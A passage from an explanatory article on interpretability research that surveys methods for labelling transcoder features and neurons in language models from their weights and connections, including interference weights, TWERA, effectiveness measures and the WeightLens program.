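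Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that these case studies rely mainly on manual analysis, a serious limit when a single transcoder layer has tens of thousands of features. GPT-2 small is also an easy case because its first-layer features often match recognizable groups of tokens. Matching features to tokens through the weights works less well in Gemma 2 2B, a later model.

### Years after the start year

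The semicolon guess was based only on upstream connections. Dunefsky and colleagues used both upstream connections and the feature's effects on the output to analyze the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a date range with a later year.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already traced how the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". On average, the model gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. To find the parts responsible, they fed selected paths through the model a version of the sentence in which the start year ended in 01. They found that a handful of attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLPs use it to favor later years. The gap was still 72.7 points when only this circuit received the real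 start year, but invalid years led by 36.6 points when everything except the circuit received it.

This identified the relevant MLPs, but each contains thousands of neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder features for two-digit numbers come from one of these MLPs and promote the years after those numbers.

A feature's inputs and outputs both matter for its label. For example, a hypothetical feature might activate on start years from 30 to 45, raise the logits of 46 to 99, and lower those of earlier years. Someone who saw only its inputs might think it represents numbers in the thirties and forties, perhaps to help the model repeat them, while someone who saw only its outputs might think it simply favors large numbers. Seeing both shows that it helps the model choose an end year after the start year. A few such features with different ranges could together account for most of the model's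 comparison of the two years.

The researchers knew the task and chose features whose activations changed with the start year, so this was not a blind test. The case shows that connections can explain what a feature does in a known task, which is easier than working out what an arbitrary feature is for.

It may also make the features look tidier than they are. Goodfire, an interpretability company, returned to the task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a cross-layer transcoder of about 590,000 features for GPT-2 small. It selected the features with the most influence on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and measured their direct effects on the end year for about 100 start years. Some features resembled a greater-than mechanism. But one of the most influential promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it could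 promote 62 after a start year of 90. Another was active only when the start year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task.

For many of these features, the activation examples didn't match the measured effects. The feature that favored years above 60 fired in ordinary text on later years in a series of dates, as if it did depend on the earlier years. Goodfire couldn't explain the mismatch, but suggested that measuring each feature's direct effect in isolation misses how features interact. Using a single prompt may also have brought in features that matter little for the task as a whole.

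The strangest feature promoted even end years after odd start years. Someone who saw only its behavior on the date prompts would call it a feature for odd and even numbers. But it activated most strongly on words just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets the feature as representing opposition in general, with odd and even as one instance. Its connections to two-digit numbers could not have revealed this, though a list of its connections to the whole vocabulary might have.

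## Which connections in the weights matter to the model?

A feature's largest virtual weights are often on connections that don't affect the model's output. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games. The strongest neighbors included a similar feature and one for Ultimate frisbee, but many of the others had no clear relation to games. Someone labeling the feature from that list would have to guess which neighbors to ignore.

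### Why unrelated features have strong connections

Virtual weights are rarely zero because so many features share one residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another, and a single transcoder layer has far more features than that. If the directions were random, the cosine of the angle between two of them would typically be about 0.036 in size (one divided by the square root of 768). Among the 24,576 features in an earlier layer, the largest cosine with a given feature would be around 0.15 by chance alone, so a useful connection has to be stronger than that to stand out.

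Training removes some of the overlap between feature directions, but only where the overlap causes errors on the training texts. Suppose a feature for Baroque music has a large virtual weight to the "snakes" feature from the earlier example, but other features keep "snakes" below its threshold whenever the music feature fires. The connection then never changes a prediction, so training doesn't shrink it.

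A connection can remain in the weights even if it makes the model somewhat worse. The music feature's decoder vector determines its connections to every later feature, so changing the vector's direction to weaken the link to "snakes" would change all the others too. If those other connections matter more, the model does better overall with the harmful one left in place.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson define an interference weight as one that links two interpretable parts of the model through the residual stream and is either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. A connection that looks odd may not be an interference weight, since the model may have learned a regularity that people haven't noticed. To tell the difference, researchers have to check what the connection does when the model runs on text.

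### Weighting a connection by how often it is in use

Ameisen and colleagues run the model on a large sample of text and record when each pair of features fires together. They then multiply the virtual weight by one of two statistics. With V for the virtual weight from feature 1 to feature 2, a₁ and a₂ for their activations, and E[…] for an average over all tokens in the sample, the results are:

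- expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × E[a₁, counted as zero wherever feature 2 is silent]
- target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) = V × E[a₁ × a₂] / E[a₂]

ERA, which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, is the average contribution of feature 1 to feature 2 over the tokens on which feature 2 fires. TWERA averages the same contributions but weights each token by how strongly feature 2 fires on it. Ameisen and colleagues prefer TWERA because a feature's weak activations often have mixed meanings.

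Suppose that "Baroque music" has a virtual weight of 6 to "snakes", twice the 3 of "the word python". A sample of ten tokens gives these activations:

| Token | "Snakes" | "The word python" | "Baroque music" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "python" in a zoo guide | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| "python" in a news story | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| "python" in a children's book | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "serpent" in a concert program | 1 | 0 | 1 |
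| Three other words in the program | 0 | 0 | 2 each |
| Three words in a weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A serpent is an old wind instrument, which is why the two features meet there at all.)

For "the word python", the ERA is 3 × (2 + 2 + 1)/10 = 1.5. For "Baroque music" it is 6 × 1/10 = 0.6, because the three tokens on which that feature fires most strongly don't count. For TWERA, the average of a₁ × a₂ is (8 + 6 + 2)/10 = 1.6 for "the word python" and 0.1 for "Baroque music", and the average activation of "snakes" is 1. This widens the gap to 4.8 versus 0.6, even though "the word python" has half the virtual weight of "Baroque music".

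Dividing by E[a₂] keeps a later feature that fires on most tokens from ranking high in the downstream list simply because it is common. It doesn't affect the order of a feature's upstream neighbors, since the divisor is the same for all of them.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. The similar feature and the one for Ultimate frisbee stayed among them, while many unrelated features dropped out.

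Ranking by TWERA, however, depends on a text sample, so it is not input-invariant. If the ten tokens had all come from concert programs, and "snakes" had fired only on "serpent", "Baroque music" would have a TWERA of 6 and "the word python" a TWERA of 0. The virtual weights would still be 6 and 3. TWERA also doesn't help with features that never fire in the sample, which have no activation examples either, because E[a₂] is zero and the formula is undefined.

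Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA, besides filtering out large interference weights, gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights because the features they connect fire together so often. A high rank can therefore reflect co-occurrence more than the connection itself. TWERA also measures only the direct path through the residual stream, so it omits effects carried by attention heads.

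TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. In the earlier table, "computer code" (virtual weight −2) silenced "snakes" in the programming manual, so the manual adds nothing to its TWERA. Only the story about the programmer's pet contributes, and the score is −0.5. If the virtual weight were −4, "computer code" would silence "snakes" in the pet story too. Its TWERA would then be 0, and it would drop out of the ranking even though its inhibition was twice as strong.

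Another way to avoid interference is to study only the features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that fired on at least 10 of them, which left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. Most of the raw virtual weights between these features were interpretable. Features that detect one of the numbers excite features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these excite features for the sum. This works for arithmetic because researchers can list every problem, but they can't list every input for a feature that may appear in any kind of text.

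Golimblevskaia and colleagues use no text and keep only the weights that are outliers among a feature's connections. A 2026 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread tests how well a feature's connections predict the effect of steering that feature. Neither approach directly shows whether a given weight improves the model's predictions.

### A model small enough to check

Turner and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer and 2.9 million parameters, so small that they could measure what individual weights do to its predictions. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP, then wrote out every connection among tokens, positions in the text, features and logits as a separate virtual weight. Some of these connections are direct and some run through one of the four attention heads. Another group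 determines which tokens the heads attend to. (The model has no normalization, so each path is a fixed product of matrices, and an error term makes up for what the transcoder gets wrong.)

This expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original's parameter count. The direct path from input tokens to output tokens has 4,096 × 4,096 of them, or about 16.8 million. These are all computed from two tables with 256 numbers per token, about 2.1 million numbers in total. Training therefore can't set each of the 16.8 million weights separately, and some of them have values that don't help the model's predictions.

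In Turner and colleagues' example, the model correctly predicts that "E" comes after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Nothing in training would have made this weight large if the model could have learned it separately from its other weights.

The rest of the model predicts "E" only when its parts are combined. Turner and colleagues split the prediction into three parts and found that the direct path scored " Mrs" highest, attention scored "ely" highest, and the MLP scored "ATION" highest. All three gave "E" a fairly high score, so it had the highest total.

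To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues measure two things. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. They estimate how far the probabilities would move without the weight, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a weight w that leads to an output token, the estimate is

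effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present) and p is the probability the model gives the output token. If p is close to zero whenever the source is active, even a large weight has little effect. For example, with s equal to 1, a weight of 3 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is nearly 180 times greater.

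Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when someone removes the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats, so lower is better. If the loss rises without the weight, the weight was helping. If it falls, the weight was harmful. For a weight that leads to an output token, removing it changes the loss on one token by

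log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the output token is the one that comes next.

When w is positive, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight frees up probability for other tokens. The second term offsets this only when the output token is correct. With w and s equal to 1 and p equal to 0.2, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.135 nats when the token is wrong and raises it by about 0.865 when the token is right. The weight therefore helps if its token comes next more than about 13.5% of the time. It can help on some texts and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger.

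The weight from "IN" to "utions" has no such balance. Since "utions" never follows "IN", the second term is always zero, and the weight raises the loss a little every time. The model can still have this weight because its effectiveness is only about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top and "E" rose to second, behind "T". The other top tokens were also plausible ways to continue a word in capitals.

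In this example, "IN" and "utions" are tokens, not learned features, and the weight between them comes straight from the original model. A poor transcoder therefore can't explain this strange connection, as it could for one between two transcoder features.

### When the largest weights mislead

One feature would be hard to label correctly using only the direct connections from tokens and positions. It fires strongly on newline tokens, which mark the ends of lines, and its 50 strongest activations are all in blocks of code that declare one item after another. But its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The newline token has a weak positive weight, far down the list, and other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, have the strongest negative weights.

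A token's position in the text affects the feature both directly and through attention, but the two effects nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues found that as one rises, the other falls by almost exactly the same amount (a slope of −0.993). Even at its largest, the sum of the two effects is only about 30% of what the feature needs to fire, so the obvious label, one about position, would be wrong.

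Most of the needed input comes through attention from earlier tokens in the code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input. The feature detects newlines mainly because the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights that inhibit it, a mechanism Turner and colleagues describe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the feature fires when its total input exceeds 5, and the surrounding code supplies 7. A newline has a direct weight of 0.3, so the total is 7.3 and the feature fires. A space has a direct weight of −6, so the total is 1 and the feature doesn't fire.

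Ranking the weights by effectiveness highlights these negative weights along with the one from the newline token. For connections to features, Turner and colleagues calculate what the feature's activation would be without the weight. An inhibitor therefore gets credit for keeping a feature silent, whereas under TWERA it gets none. The ranked list alone still doesn't provide a label, because a reader has to work out that code excites the feature through attention and that the direct weights only determine where it may fire.

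A feature for Chinese text is at the other extreme, because its raw output weights are enough to interpret it correctly. Its largest positive weights go to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights go to pieces of words in the Latin alphabet, such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are also helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness barely changes the list.

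A third feature falls between these two. It responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest output weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top.

The raw weights therefore give a good label for some features and a bad one for others, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone. The coherence of the Chinese list is some evidence for its label, because unrelated tokens are unlikely to share a script. But the French feature's list also has a coherent group at the top, and that group suggests the wrong label.

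### How much can researchers throw away?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a network simple enough to read. Turner and colleagues tried this by deleting weights, starting with the least effective. Deleting 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which is like lowering the probability of the correct token by 1%. Deleting 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats, or 7%. The model's original loss is 3.38 nats, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 8.32. Deleting the same number of weights starting with the smallest raised the loss far more.

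In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and in each family the top helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. This favors labels based on a feature's few strongest connections, provided those connections are ranked by effectiveness.

Reading the whole network would still be hard, because keeping 15% of the 331 million weights leaves about 50 million, in a model with one layer. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer, the model became much worse.

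A better measure than effectiveness probably wouldn't help much, because so many weights are useful. In a separate sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Many of those averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but the clearly helpful weights still make up tens of percent of the sample. Most of them help very little, though. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, which is still about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%.

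The harmful weights in this sample together reduce the model's performance by less than a tenth of what the helpful weights add. Interference therefore hinders people trying to interpret the model much more than it hurts the model's performance.

These results all come from one tiny model, and Turner and colleagues say that their measurements don't scale well to frontier models. They regard ERA and TWERA as rough substitutes for effectiveness and found that expected attribution gave quite similar results in their model. But that model has only one layer, so it has no features in the middle of a long chain, which are the ones that most need labels. A weight between two such features can affect the output only through the computation that follows.

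Turner and colleagues conclude that the remaining complexity comes more from their choice of units than from interference. For example, the rule "a token that ends a word goes before one that begins a word" takes millions of weights to write out for every pair of tokens, but only one if the units are "ends a word" and "begins a word".

### Training features to have fewer connections

Researchers can also train the features to have few connections, rather than sorting the connections afterward. In an early attempt, they trained a transcoder on an MLP that already had an SAE on its output, and penalized strong weights between the transcoder's features and the SAE's. It didn't work well. The transcoder's features often responded to several unrelated things, and their connections to the SAE features looked bizarre.

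In a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder, every virtual weight has a switch that training sets to on or off for all texts, and a penalty discourages leaving switches on. A feature receives input from upstream features only through weights that are switched on. In the SAE pairs that Farnik and colleagues trained, by contrast, few connections are strong on any one text, but the strong ones can change from text to text. Turner and colleagues note that the sparsely connected transcoder targets interference directly. A weight between two features that never fire together doesn't improve the reconstruction, so the penalty should switch it off.

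In a first trial on Pythia-70m, a model with six layers, the reconstruction error grew as the number of connections fell. With about 100 connections per feature, many features and their neighbors were readable, but a large share of the features never fired. The features also tended to be too narrow. A later feature might need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" instead of one to "animal", which uses up connections that the penalty was supposed to save. The trial didn't compare the surviving connections with the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder, so it is unclear how much the training improved them.

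The simpler network may also no longer work like the original. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers avoid this in one sense, because the sparse network is the model rather than an imitation of it. But Turner and colleagues cite a replication which found that the small circuits extracted from such models can be unfaithful to what the models compute, so a short, readable list of connections may still be wrong.

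### Splitting up the weights instead

A transcoder imitates an MLP with a different kind of function, and its features may not correspond to anything the MLP's own parameters do. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) instead split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far its input points in one direction and writes the result in another, so it has something like an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The subcomponents and a remainder term add up exactly to the original matrix.

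There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. To find a useful one, Braun and colleagues train the subcomponents so that as few as possible are necessary on any one input. To check that the rest are unnecessary, they remove them, in whole or in part, and require the model's output to stay nearly the same. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because two subcomponents with opposite effects can cancel out, so removing both would leave the output unchanged even though removing only one would change it. They therefore also search for the combination of removals that changes the output the most.

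Braun and colleagues report that their subcomponents are about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to split one concept into many. The method also works on attention layers, where it finds computations spread over several heads. They used it to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Subcomponents are appealing for labeling because a connection between them is a fact about the model's own parameters rather than a transcoder's.

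However, it doesn't get rid of interference. Turner and colleagues point out that subcomponents also communicate through the residual stream, so multiplying one by the next gives virtual weights that have the same kind of problem.

### Going back to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because they thought neurons mixed unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata had helped find the car neuron in InceptionV1 whose information spreads over dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, with the dog neurons also carrying information about cars for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that the connections reflect ordinary generalization.

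In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. An apparent mixture is often one concept that has grown, as in a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the exact share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

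Some neurons appear to mix unrelated concepts only because researchers look just at the text before an activation. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show this more systematically by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have little in common, and an automated label based on them doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

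A neuron could pass this test even if it contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, but it would then need two labels. To study this, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, trace which upstream neurons drive a neuron and which downstream neurons use its output, then group the results. They find that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one group or one that matters far more than the others.

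Evidence also suggests that models use few neurons at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations and loss rose by only 2.9%, but this was in one model, in which only some groups of neurons run on each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token, which is what matters for tracing connections, grew about twentyfold.

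Earlier comparisons also favored transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoder features clearly beat neurons on all their measures, even after they removed the neurons' weak activations. The newer work uses different models and focuses more on outputs. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, and the question is still open.

Even if neurons turn out to be easy to label, their connections will need filtering. The weight from "IN" to "utions" would exist no matter which units someone chose for the middle of the model. There are fewer neurons than transcoder features, which should make chance overlaps less extreme, but neurons share the same residual stream.

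Connections are also harder to read from the weights in many recent models, because each neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream, passes one through a threshold-like function, and multiplies the results. An upstream neuron's effect through one dot product therefore depends on the value of the other, which varies with the text. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, such a neuron still writes along one fixed vector, so the weights alone show which tokens it directly promotes. But unlike with a transcoder feature, no single fixed number describes how strongly another neuron drives it.

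## How can a program write a label from a feature's neighbors?

Dunefsky and colleagues read the connections of nine features by hand. Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 transcoder features in each of its 26 layers, too many to read that way. A program can use a cruder method, copying the labels of a feature's strongest neighbors and discarding whatever doesn't fit. Golimblevskaia and colleagues wrote such a program, called WeightLens. Its labels are lists of tokens, so it needs no collection of texts and, in its basic form, no explainer model.

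### The steps of WeightLens

The program goes through the model one layer at a time, starting with the first, and does the following for each feature:

1. It takes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token, and keeps the tokens that are outliers.
2. It takes the dot product of the encoder vector with the decoder vector of every feature in every earlier layer, and again keeps the outliers. The feature inherits the token lists that the program has already written for these neighbors.
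3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and drops the tokens that don't activate the feature.
4. It takes the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with the unembedding vector of every token. The outliers are the tokens that the feature promotes, and one version of the label includes them.
5. It merges different forms of the same word, so that "plot" and "plots" become one entry.

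An outlier is a connection with a high z-score, meaning it lies many standard deviations above the average. The choice of cutoff matters because a feature has so many connections. If a feature's dot products with Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens followed a bell curve, about 350 tokens would lie more than three standard deviations above the average by chance, and about eight more than four. Unlike a list of the top ten connections, a cutoff can return nothing, which is the right result when no connection stands out.

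For the program, Golimblevskaia and colleagues assume that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the feature's other connections. They also assume that a token should activate the feature regardless of context if the weights strongly support that token and it fits the feature's concept.

The condition in the first assumption is necessary but not sufficient, as the large weight from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' tiny model shows. Step 3 is meant to catch connections like this one.

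Step 3 can't fully check the second assumption, because it runs each token alone, without any context. In the three-dimensional example, "python" passes the test for the "snakes" feature if, on its own, it activates the feature for the word and not the one for computer code. But "snakes" doesn't activate on the same word in a programming manual.

The labels also don't come purely from the weights, because step 3 requires running the model. A program could even skip the weights, run the model on each token in the vocabulary by itself, and record which features fire. For Gemma, that would take about a hundredth of the 24 million tokens that Golimblevskaia and colleagues processed for another of their methods, and it would find every token that WeightLens could accept. The weights help explain why each token activates the feature, and they filter out tokens that activate it incidentally. It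 is hard to tell how much this filter improves the labels, because both baselines in the evaluation are labels from activation examples.

### How the "all" feature gets its label

The feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on forms of "all" shows why inheritance is useful. The top tokens in its own projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". Someone might see a theme in them, since each is the last word of a name (Phnom Penh, Charles de Gaulle, Kaiser Permanente), but step 3 removes them.

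The program can get the right word for the layer 20 feature from a neighbor. A feature in layer 18 has an extremely strong fixed connection to it, and the layer 18 feature's projection does make sense, with strong connections to "All", "all" and "ALL". The program labels layer 18 before layer 20, so it can reuse that list in the layer 20 feature's label.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues checked this account against a graph of the prompt "The team completed all". The two largest contributions to each feature on that prompt were:

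| Feature | Largest contribution | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| "All" feature in layer 18 | embedding of "all", +60.67 | a feature in layer 0, +8.39 |
| "All" feature in layer 20 | embedding of "all", +8.91 | the layer 18 feature, +8.03 |

The layer 18 feature gets about seven times as much input from the token as from anything else, so it is close to a plain detector for the word. The layer 20 feature gets almost as much input from the layer 18 feature as from the token. These features show the two kinds of response to a token that WeightLens can find: direct responses, and responses through an earlier feature that detects the token.

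The connection from layer 0 in the first row also stands out in the weights, as the one from layer 18 does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say this supports their first assumption, but concede that the connections may not appear in every text that contains "all". The support is thin because it comes from a single prompt and a couple of related features.

### When a sensible neighbor fails the test

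Step 3 can also remove tokens that describe the feature correctly. A feature in layer 3 of the same model fires on Python code that draws charts with matplotlib, a plotting library. One of its strong upstream neighbors, in layer 2, responds to tokens such as "plots" and "plotted", but these tokens don't activate the layer 3 feature when they are the model's only input. The token "receptor", which has no obvious link to charts, has a strong direct connection to the feature and does activate it. WeightLens therefore keeps "receptor" and discards the plotting words.

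"Receptor" often appears in the texts that activate the feature most, so it isn't a mistake. An explainer model wrote the feature's published label, "snippets of python code using matplotlib", from activation examples. Each method seems to have found a part of the feature that the other missed.

The plotting words could have failed for two reasons. The neighbor may help activate the feature only when something else in the text also suggests code, so that "plots" alone falls short of the threshold. Or the connection may be interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that it's impossible to tell which from the weights, and that someone would have to analyze particular inputs.

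In another case, the test works as intended on a layer 21 feature that fires mainly on insects that live on plants, especially larvae. The features it connects to most strongly in the weights include one for questions and FAQ pages, and others whose tokens are only partly related to insects. Because the program tests tokens one at a time, it can keep the insect words from a mixed neighbor and drop the rest.

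The program can't distinguish these two cases, because in both a strong neighbor supplies tokens that don't activate the feature. People call one a false negative and the other a successful filter because they have seen the texts that activate the features, and know that plotting belongs with matplotlib and that FAQ pages don't belong with larvae. Nobody could make that judgment about a feature that never activates on the available text, and a label from the weights would be most useful for those features.

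The test could also accept too many candidates. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split into subcomponents, two subcomponents of an attention layer tend to activate on the tokens right after the first token of a text. They seem to respond to position more than to meaning. When the program runs a token alone, that token is also at the start of a text. If a transcoder feature responded to that position, almost any candidate would pass, and the feature's label would be a list of unrelated words, even though each one does activate the feature.

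### Which features end up with a label

WeightLens produces a validated label for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These figures measure how many features have a label, and even a badly incomplete label can count, such as "receptor" for the matplotlib feature. The older method, which writes labels from activation examples, also tends to produce poor labels for the features that WeightLens leaves unlabeled.

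The share of features with a validated label depends strongly on layer depth. The program is well suited to the early layers, where many features fire reliably on specific tokens. In Gemma and Llama, the share falls in the middle layers and partly recovers in the later ones, but stays below its early level.

Features in Gemma's layer 12 are the hardest to label from the weights, even though only about six are active on an average token and sparse activity usually makes features easier to interpret. Most of them respond to very specific patterns in context, so few tokens activate them without that context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues could see a meaningful pattern in the unvalidated connections of one layer 12 feature, whose published label is about describing a process or methodology, but they had no principled way to separate such patterns from noise.

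By layer 21, many of the token-based features fire on a word and promote what usually comes after it, as in "apologize for" or "will be". Explaining these features requires both the word and the promoted tokens from step 4.

GPT-2 has no such dip in the middle. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the likely reason is rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 doesn't. These encode the distance between two tokens by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare, which makes the computation less linear. That may be right, but the models also differ in size and training data, and their transcoders come from three research groups, so we can't tell from this comparison what causes the dip.

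A feature without a validated list can't contribute to the labels of later features. But every layer takes input directly from all earlier layers, so a token's identity can reach a late feature even if hardly any feature in the middle layers has a label. For example, the "all" feature in layer 18 has a strong connection from layer 0.

### A pooled list is not a concept

One can write the rule for a feature's list compactly. If D(f) is the set of tokens that stand out in feature f's own projection and N(f) is the set of earlier features that stand out as its neighbors, then

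L(f) = the tokens in D(f), or in L(g) for any g in N(f), that activate f when run alone.

The rule treats neighbors as alternatives. If one neighbor responds to "cat" and another to "lizard", the candidates are "cat" and "lizard", and a reader who sees both on the final list can infer "animals". This is the right way to combine the evidence for the surname endings in GPT-2 and for the different forms of "all".

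But many features fire only when several things are present together. Dunefsky and colleagues labeled one such feature "semicolons in academic citations". Pooling their evidence would give a list like "(", "Hawkins", "1971" and ";". Since the feature fires on semicolons, step 3 would delete everything except possibly the semicolon, and the label would no longer mention citations. WeightLens wouldn't even find the parenthesis, the surname and the year, because it uses only direct connections and these tokens reach the feature through attention heads.

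The rule also means that every token on a list must have stood out in some feature's own projection. The program can pass tokens along or drop them, but it can't produce new descriptions such as "academic citation" or "a year later than the start year". It also can't record what suppresses a feature, because it keeps only tokens that activate the feature. For the square-bracket feature that Ge and colleagues studied, the program would have to leave out the closing bracket, which suppresses the feature.

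Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tried having an explainer model, GPT-4o-mini, turn the lists into a phrase. The model receives the tokens that activate the feature, the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens it suppresses. The researchers instruct the model to look for a common theme and warn it that the promoted and suppressed lists may contain noise. If the activating tokens have no theme, the model may join them instead. In one example in the prompt, the activating tokens are "on" and "pada" (an Indonesian preposition), the promoted token is "behalf", and the correct label is the token "on" in the phrase "on behalf of".

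That label conveys something that neither list conveys on its own. However, the explainer model still receives only tokens, without information about which neighbor supplied each one, how strong the connection was, or whether two tokens came from features with very different meanings. In the evaluation, its labels scored about the same as the plain lists.

### Giving an explainer model the neighbors' labels

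A program could instead show the explainer model the neighbors themselves. For each strong upstream neighbor, the prompt would give its label, the sign and strength of the connection, and whether the connection is direct or runs through an attention head from an earlier token. The explainer model would then have to infer what kind of text contains all of this together. A separate list could describe the downstream neighbors. Ameisen and colleagues did something close to this by hand for features in the middle layers, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their automated pipeline lacks this step.

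The labels of a feature's neighbors can reveal what the feature does when the tokens it fires on don't. In one group of texts, a feature in layer 21 of Gemma often fires on words like "and", "our", "in" and "the", which would make a poor label. But the upstream features that drive it in those texts include one for arms and other body parts, one for diseases of joints and bones, and one for medical procedures on animals. Together, these suggest that the feature relates to body parts in medical writing, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that it does help the model produce the names of body parts in these texts. However, the researchers interpreted the neighbors themselves instead of having a program do it, and they took the connections from particular texts rather than from the weights alone.

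Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, can draw graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention units as well as transcoder features. For each attention unit, a panel shows readers a list of the features that contribute most to the unit's attention from one position to another. A program could pass a similar list, with labels attached, to an explainer model.

The explainer model would bring back some of the problems that WeightLens avoids. Language models are good at finding a theme in almost anything, and one that received "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" might confidently answer "the last words of proper names". The program can test each entry in a token list by running it. The closest equivalent for a phrase is to have a model write several texts that fit the label and see whether the feature fires on them. Without that check, an explanation of interference can seem as plausible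 as an explanation of a real mechanism.

### Which labels have to come first

A program that uses neighbors' labels has to write those labels first. To explain what triggers a feature, it works from early layers to late ones. It labels features in the first layer from the tokens, features in the second from the tokens and the first layer, and so on. Transcoder features in the same layer don't feed into one another, so the program can label them in any order. Attention doesn't change the order of the layers, because a head that copies from an earlier position still copies what earlier layers wrote there.

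To label features by what they do, the program works in reverse, from the last layer to the first. Features in the last layer can affect only the output tokens, so the tokens they promote and suppress describe their effects completely, apart from the final normalization. The program can then describe each feature in the layer before by the tokens that feature promotes and the last-layer features it drives, and repeat this for each earlier layer.

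WeightLens makes only the first of these passes. It computes promoted tokens separately for each feature and doesn't carry them back to earlier layers, so its labels omit any effect a feature has through later features.

The program has to keep two labels for each feature, one for what triggers it and one for what it does, and must never fill a gap in one with the other. For example, the layer 20 feature inherited the label "all" from the layer 18 feature. If the program skipped the second pass and used labels from the first to describe effects, it would describe the layer 18 feature's effect as "excites the 'all' feature in layer 20". That description would just repeat the layer 18 feature's own label and leave out what the model does with the word.

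### How a wrong label spreads

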